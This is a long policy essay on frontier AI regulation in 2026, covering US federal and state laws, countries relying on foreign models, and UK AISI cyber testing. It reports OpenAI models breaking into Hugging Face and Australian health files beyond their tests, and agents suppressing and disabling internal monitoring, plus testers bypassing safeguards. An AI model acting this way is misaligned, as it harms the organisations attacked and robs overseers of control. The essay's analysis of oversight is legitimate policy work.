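Events in June made the scheme look less voluntary. Citing national security, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its latest models, and White House officials reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had in effect created a compulsory licence, and that nobody, including the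 officials in charge, knew how to qualify for it. Ball's employer had an interest in the outcome, and two short restrictions are not a permanent licensing system. But companies that have seen the government suspend a rival's product will probably not feel free to refuse a request for access.

The administration finished the testing framework by early August and discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and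 found the review "productive".

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a hacking test could help an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had connections in the White House. A developer whose model fails also can't tell whether the reason was safety or politics.

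### The accord of 29 September 2026

After September's warnings of extinction, the heads of the leading companies went to the White House. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page document there, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

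1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

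Banks use a similar structure, in which the people who take risks, the people who check them and the auditors report to the board separately. This structure could have helped in July, when OpenAI's staff didn't know for days what their models were doing. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so it could truthfully approve a weak system that worked as designed.

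Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* confirms that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The promises may still have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it might have a case against a company that advertised an outside audit but never held one. Trump did not list the FTC among the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

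The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the joint commitment as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considers it a positive step that leaves questions open.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House said that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. The change doesn't affect how any system is regulated, but it can mislead readers. A federal document on "super intelligence" might now concern ordinary software, such as a program that sorts tax forms, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability.

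### What California, New York and Illinois require

California passed the first state law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore requires much of what the better companies were already doing.

The law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes both the original training and later refinement. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

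The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information already publicly available in a similar form and lawful federal government activity.

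A large developer has to disclose the following.

| What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | At all times, with a review at least once a year and important changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | No later than release |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
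| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The company can black out trade secrets and security details in its public documents, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and may not punish those who warn the authorities of a serious danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover or more.

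SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. The text of the California law supports this, but each company sets its own commitments. A company that promises in its framework to delay any model that fails a certain biological test must do so, though it can weaken that promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

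New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The original bill differed markedly from California's law, but the March 2026 amendment brought the two closely into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* predicts that companies will design their incident procedures around New York's stricter rules. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says this geographic limit may help the law survive a claim that it interferes with trade between states.

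Illinois signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same revenue test and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, and provides for incident reports and civil penalties. Its main addition is an annual audit by an outside firm, starting in 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own standards. The audit has the same weakness as the accord's third layer, but it is mandatory.

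Other states may go further. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI backed a narrower version. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent verification organisations and then an executive order to speed them up. Both companies had endorsed the laws.

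### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. A later effort to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considered burdensome.

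Supporters of a single federal rule have a good practical argument that 50 different reporting systems would take up safety staff's time without making anyone safer, since a model is the same product in Chicago and Los Angeles. Even some of the states' defenders accept part of this argument. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that governors acknowledge Washington has more power than they do to deal with AI's dangers. But Trump wants to remove the state rules while opposing federal ones that could replace them.

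Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the December executive order works mainly through lawsuits and money. States have continued to legislate since then. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order, and legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states by July, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), although most of those bills don't concern catastrophic risk. Despite the number of bills, frontier developers face fairly consistent rules, because the three main laws closely resemble each other. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) adds that all three let a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

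Congress has not passed a law on systemic or existential risk from AI. Bills from both parties would require outside audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and ways to shut down dangerous systems. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in September asking it to act. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had made earlier congressional recommendations obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

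At the end of November, Tam reported in *United States*, an overview for companies, that none of the bills had become law. The midterm elections on 3 November had not broken the deadlock. Any bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

Since the elections, most activity has been in the courts. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Their suit relies on state law against unfair business practices, as does the California attorney general's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later.

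The nonprofits probably have the harder case. California generally lets private plaintiffs sue under this law only if the practice has cost them money or property, a condition that doesn't apply to the attorney general. The nonprofits also want a judge to stop an entire line of research at five companies because of harm that has not yet happened. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can point to an actual break-in, and his demands are narrower. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties.

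### What OpenAI had to report in July 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 clearly covers a large enough prototype even if the developer never intends to sell it, because the duty to report incidents depends on how much computing power was used to train the model, not on whether it was released. The incident form includes a question about whether the case involved internal use.

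The difficulty is what SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require physical injury or actual catastrophic harm. Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But it is unclear whether the models deceived anyone at OpenAI or found a way past its barriers without doing so. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

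If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. Counting from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly identified its models as the intruders, the deadline would have been 5 August, or 24 July under New York's 72-hour rule. Both dates fall after OpenAI's announcement, so the authorities would not have learned of the incident much sooner under either rule. A report would have been more useful in May, when OpenAI's agents had reportedly hijacked two Hugging Face accounts, but no state law required one for such a near miss. GovAI recommends extending the reporting rules to near misses and to incidents during training and testing, with independent investigations of the serious ones.

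Another discovery fits SB 53's fourth category better. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by deceiving the company, the remaining question would be whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

No federal rule required a report either. The June order concerns access to models before release, and the main federal law against hacking generally applies to people who break in intentionally, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done. If the September accord had existed in July, the models' behavior would plainly have violated its first promise, that they would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The outside auditor and the board committee might have heard about it, but the company would have had no obligation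 to the government. SB 53 also doesn't let any official halt a test. Four months after the event, Bonta had to go to court and rely on older laws.

### Should companies police themselves?

The argument for self-policing starts from what developers know about their models, since they build them, run the tests and employ most of the people who understand the results. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* concludes that nobody in government can or should work out the rules. Trump similarly said that it was very hard for outsiders "to come out and get into these models".

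Companies know the most about their own systems, but they also have the strongest reasons to overlook what they know. Duball relays a New York Times report that staff raised concerns about security at OpenAI months before the July break-in and that the company ignored them. Outsiders can also see things that a developer misses, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion before the two companies had spoken. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, describes a compromise in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. This uses the companies' expertise without depending on their candour. But it requires officials who can tell a good safety report from a bad one, and the study finds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

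Defenders of self-policing also argue that rules quickly become outdated. Lawmakers take years to write a detailed rule, and developers release new flagship models every few months. The sponsors of the three state laws concede much of this. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they ask the companies to negotiate their own independently verified agreement because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

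This objection is strong against a law that prescribes one particular test, but weaker against SB 53, which lets companies choose their tests and requires them to review those tests every year. Having no rules also doesn't guarantee that the government will leave companies alone. In June it used export controls, which were made for other purposes, and companies had to negotiate without knowing the standard. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A company planning a release might well prefer a slightly outdated rule to unpredictable government intervention.

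The argument that persuades Trump most is that China would gain, because Chinese developers have longer to catch up if American rules delay a model. Epoch AI estimates the average American lead at seven months, so a compulsory 90-day review could use up a large part of it, at least for customers waiting for the product, though the company could keep working on its next model in the meantime. A 15-day deadline for reporting an accident takes up some lawyers' time but doesn't delay a release. Chinese developers already need official acceptance before they launch a public chatbot. Competition with China is therefore a reason to keep reviews short, but a poor reason to oppose disclosure.

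*City Journal* also argues that self-regulation works because companies want to avoid outside regulation. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who observes that the threat of such regulation falls when an industry governs itself effectively. By the same reasoning, companies have less incentive to govern themselves when the threat is weak, and the president who praises their self-policing also opposes federal legislation and tries to block state laws. The threat of lawsuits may be a stronger incentive. Anthropic warned investors in September that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

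Some supporters of self-regulation want a body with enforcement powers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly, which would address the concerns behind the first two arguments for self-policing. But Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory, and the companies the body supervised would fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and warned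 that its success would depend on the details of its design.

These arrangements do little to stop customers from using AI carelessly. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to every patient record can cause serious harm even if the developer has fully followed its framework. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as regulating frontier developers, and that developers can't be expected to manage the risk alone.

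## Light regulation and waiting: countries that mostly use models built elsewhere

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to supervise. People in their countries use models made in the United States or China, so any rules have to work on foreign companies that could leave the market.

Many of these governments either choose light regulation or wait, and the two strategies are easy to confuse because neither produces much law. A government that chooses light regulation has decided that imposing few binding duties will serve its people best, usually because it wants the benefits of AI quickly and thinks existing laws cover most of the harms. A government that waits has postponed that decision and plans to copy or adapt whatever rules the leading powers settle on. A serious accident at home should make a light regulator reconsider its policy, while a waiting government is more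 likely to react to a new law in the United States, China or the European Union.

Waiting can save a small ministry from writing technical rules that it soon has to rewrite. But it depends on the leading AI countries acting, and the US Congress has passed nothing on catastrophic risk, while China's binding rules mostly concern chatbots. In September, a New York Times report in The Indian Express grouped India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya as countries with a lighter touch or a wait-and-see approach. By November, Japan and Australia had both proposed binding duties. Canada, whose proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, and Kenya, which published a national AI strategy that year, seem closer to waiting.

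### South Korea's duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for very large systems a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although the EU's duties on systemic risk had begun to apply five months earlier.

Under Article 32 of the Act, a company must find, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), these duties apply only if a system passes the compute threshold, uses the most advanced technology, and threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. In January the ministry believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. That position is harder to maintain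 now, because OpenAI already follows Californian rules that use the same compute figure, and its models have since broken into other organisations' systems.

The Act applies to systems abroad if they affect Korean users or markets, as Cooley (2026), an American law firm, points out. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Officials expect this to apply to only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI, according to Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*

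The penalties are very light. A company pays a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a problem, and the maximum is 30 million won, which is 0.003% of the revenue at which a foreign company must appoint a representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, adds that the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths. Officials may extend this grace period depending on international standards, so South Korea is partly waiting too.

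South Korean lawmakers want to go further. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) describes one bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, and another that would make companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance. But safety is a small part of the debate. Of the 274 AI bills that the presidential AI strategy council sorted by subject, 157 were on developing AI or spreading its use and 15 were on safety and trust, according to OhmyNews. The same council has created a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027. The government doesn't intend to slow down in the meantime. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that the country was in no position to do so.

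### Japan's move from guidance to orders

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is the clearest example of light regulation by choice. It lets the government investigate providers and give them guidance, but providers can decline to answer without being fined. Some did decline, according to a draft reform that a government panel presented on 27 November 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* also connects the reform to a rise in cyberattacks that use AI. Japan therefore seems to have changed course because of its own experience.

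Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) describes Japan's plan to fine AI companies, including foreign ones. New duties would apply only to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Their providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They would also have to tell the government when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Officials would first recommend a correction, then order it, and could punish a company only for defying the order or a demand for information. Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official draft gives no figure.

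The panel has left many other questions open, including whether officials may inspect a company's premises and how quickly a company must report an incident. The draft refers to the laws of California, New York and Illinois for the reporting deadline. The government plans to consult the public and send a bill to parliament in 2027.

On 9 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, named loss of control over AI, not only misuse, as a security problem at an online meeting hosted by France, according to the technology site ASCII. Japan then declined to join the meeting's outcome document, and a government spokesman said it was too early to commit to one approach.

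### India, Singapore and Brazil

India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that list loss of control among the risks of AI but create no new legal duties (Hill 2025). The Takshashila Institution describes India's approach as relying on self-regulation and voluntary disclosure, with a governance group and a safety institute still being set up at the end of 2025. The light approach is also deliberate, since India's strategy puts growth and public services first.

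Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and industry-specific rules, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). The country puts more effort into safety research, which can influence developers without binding them. In 2025 it brought together scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, to write the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. The list covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release.

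Brazil's Senate passed a comprehensive AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house has not completed its work on it. The bill would add duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a term it defines mainly by effects on fundamental rights. Fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation, or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

### If the July break-in had hit another country

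OpenAI's models attacked an American company in July, so none of these countries had an obvious reason to intervene. The table compares how each country's AI rules would have applied if the victim had been one of its own companies. It focuses on AI rules because ordinary hacking laws usually require intent, as they do in the United States.

| Country | Largest danger named | Power over a foreign developer | A July-style attack on a local company |
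|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Broad, serious harm to life, safety or rights | Orders, then small fines | The flagship may be covered; the prototype is doubtful |
| Japan, current law | None of this scale | Questions and guidance | Officials could ask, and OpenAI could refuse |
| Japan, draft | Mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks | Orders, then penalties | OpenAI would probably have to report the flagship's part |
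| India | Loss of control, in guidelines | None specific to AI | No AI-specific duty |
| Singapore | Loss of control, in research priorities | None specific to AI | No AI-specific duty |
| Brazil, Senate bill | Systemic risk | Fines | Probably outside, because the bill exempts testing before release |

None of the laws or bills mentions human extinction. The prototype is again the main difficulty, because it had no users in Seoul or Tokyo. Even for the flagship, South Korea's Article 32 requires a company to report how it has carried out its duties, not to give prompt notice of an attack.

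An OpenAI agent reached private files on Australia's health-statistics portal in June. The company didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had technically broken any law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

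On 10 November his government promised mandatory rules and a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include rapid incident reports, independent evaluation of models and security controls "across all stages of development and deployment". They would apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. On that wording, the law could cover a test of a prototype in California, which the EU's rules probably don't cover. But ministers haven't published a draft law or thresholds, and an Australian inspector would struggle to check a test on another continent. A review for the government also suggested considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

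### What dependence exposes a country to

Countries that rely on foreign models may never get access to them, or may lose it suddenly, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. Bae admitted to South Korea's parliament in October that the government had no access to Claude Mythos, according to *종일 프런티어AI 공방* (이, 2026). He said Mythos had prompted work in April on a national frontier model, which he called a strategic asset. An opposition lawmaker described a planned company with 16 trillion won in capital, 5 trillion of it public. The total is about $11 billion, or roughly 2% of what analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone. That might pay for a capable model, but it probably wouldn't keep South Korea at the frontier.

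Attackers may also have better models than defenders do. The July test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results in which Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and every other model in the comparison solved fewer than 15. Defenders need the same skill to tell which flaws are urgent, so a country without the best models has a much weaker tool. Open-weight models may close the gap within months, but attackers will have them too.

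The speed of AI models makes this worse. Hindustan Times' *The machine that picked its own lock* cites an estimate that OpenAI's models did in hours what would take a skilled hacker a couple of weeks. A health ministry with only a few security staff can't respond at that pace by hand.

Dependent countries also have no say in how developers build the models. A company abroad decides which requests a model refuses, which languages it handles well and how much testing is enough. Hugging Face found in July that American models' safeguards blocked its investigation. A hospital in Nairobi would have less chance than Hugging Face of persuading a developer to make an exception. Chinese open-weight models avoid that problem, but their developers work under Chinese rules on political content. Albanese warned in July against leaving national security to "foreign monopolies", according to Information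 Age.

### How much influence these countries have

The pessimistic argument is that a few American and Chinese companies decide which models to train and how to contain them, and other governments can only fine these companies or ban their products. A ban would hurt a country's own people more than the developer, so the threat of one isn't credible. A ban also wouldn't stop an attack by an escaped model, or by a criminal using an open-weight one.

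This underestimates the value of market access. A developer will compare the cost of a country's rules with what it earns there. Suppose a country brings in $50 million of profit a year. The developer would spend perhaps $1 million adapting a safety report it had already written for California and the EU, but it would leave rather than delay its next model worldwide for 60 days, which might cost billions. A middle-sized country can therefore reinforce rules that a larger market has set, but it can't easily impose much stricter ones alone. This is why Japan's borrowing of American reporting deadlines makes sense. The fines planned in Japan and already law in South Korea would mean little to a large developer, so the pressure has to come from the possibility of losing the market. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, describes Albanese's July policy speech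 as a clear signal that access to Australia will come with conditions.

Some countries also control things that developers need. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in AI chips. Withholding it would get the US government's attention, but it would also damage South Korea's exports and its most important alliance, so the memory supply is more useful as a reason for others to listen than as a threat. Australia has land and renewable energy to offer, and its government hopes that companies training models there will give it more "access and influence". Australian officials could then inspect a training site under Australian law. But until a company has built the site, it can choose a country with fewer requirements.

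To test AI models, a country needs skilled people more than a large market. A public institute can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It can test a commercial model through an ordinary account, but it needs the developer's help to switch off the safeguards. A small country that finds a serious flaw can warn everyone. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to do this work.

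Joint action would help most, because a developer could hardly leave Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil together, even if it could leave Australia alone. But each country can also hope to attract investment by requiring less of developers than its neighbours do, and Japan's refusal to join the French document shows how hard it is to agree even on a text.

Countries that mostly use models built elsewhere have little control over training. None of them could stop a dangerous run in California or Hangzhou, and none could prevent a global catastrophe alone. But they can collect incident reports, set conditions for selling a model and prepare for emergencies at home with little or no cooperation from abroad. Australia, for instance, could check that inbox more than once a day.

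## Government testing of models: the United Kingdom and its counterparts

Britain also relies mostly on models from American companies, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Britain has passed no law on frontier AI, but unlike most countries in this position, it has a public body, UK AISI, with enough specialists to test the most advanced models, often before their release.

### What a government test involves

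In an evaluation, testers give a model set tasks under known conditions and record what it does. An audit compares a company's conduct with a standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. Approval to release a model is a decision by someone with the legal power to refuse. Suppose a model might help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Evaluators would measure how much further beginners get with the model than without it. Auditors would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results. A regulator with approval powers would decide whether the company could release the model. UK AISI only evaluates models, so its tests have no legal pass or fail.

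A government test usually begins with an access agreement, which sets which version of the model the testers get, for how long, and what they may publish. The developer sometimes supplies a version with reduced safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. Testers may then attack the normal version to find out how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

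The tasks mostly test for dangerous abilities. In cyber tests, a model might have to solve short hacking puzzles or take over a simulated company network. Biology tests include both questions about laboratory work and trials in which novices attempt such work with a model's help. Autonomy tests check whether an agent can finish long projects, or obtain money and computing power, without human help.

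To give its scores a point of comparison, UK AISI estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a year would be clear progress. The institute accepts that the measure is inexact, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for models, and some that people find hard are easy for models.

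Finally, the testers report to the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. CAISI reported two flaws to OpenAI, which could then fix them. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

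### How Britain built a testing body without a law

The British government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into an institute that November. It hired researchers from AI companies and universities. The institute couldn't punish anyone, so companies risked fairly little by cooperating. The science department, DSIT, reported in 2026 that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

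DSIT allotted the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. In October 2026, the Chancellor added £120 million without saying what period it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, this would raise the annual budget by half, to £90 million. In *Budget Bytes*, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, counts the increase as a win for its own lobbying, so companies evidently don't see the institute as much of a threat.

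The institute's first public survey of its results, in December 2025, found rapid progress. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Models also outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. Safeguards improved too, although the institute's testers got round those of every system they tested. Finding a general method of getting round the safety rules took them only minutes for one model, but several hours for a later one.

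Those hacking figures were soon out of date. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network was small and weakly defended, so the institute began building harder ones.

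### The Zero Energy test, December 2026

The hardest of these is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research. The model's only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research section.

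The designers of The Last Ones planted a route for the attacker to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed there only by finding an unintended one. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
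| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the test network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its experts badly underestimated the pace of progress, which they had documented only months earlier.

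GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. Its rate on a real network could be much lower. The developers' safeguards against hacking were off during the test. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. The testers had switched off one protective feature of Windows for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

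A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute as describing this position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already partly inside the network but had no login. The result is better evidence of what these models can do after getting into a network than of how easily they get in. The institute plans separate tests from inside and outside the network.

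On the other hand, the models might have done better with a human hacker guiding them, better supporting software or a larger budget, so the institute treats these results as the minimum they can do. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since many real networks are less well defended than Zero Energy. Haigh also expects open-weight models with comparable hacking ability during 2027.

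### Voluntary access and the missing AI bill

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. In June, the US government had briefly barred foreign users from two other Anthropic models.

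Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model and that OpenAI might do the same. OpenAI, at least, kept cooperating, and says that UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. But a testing programme that lets developers withhold individual models is least reliable when a developer has something to hide, or when its own government does not want it to take part.

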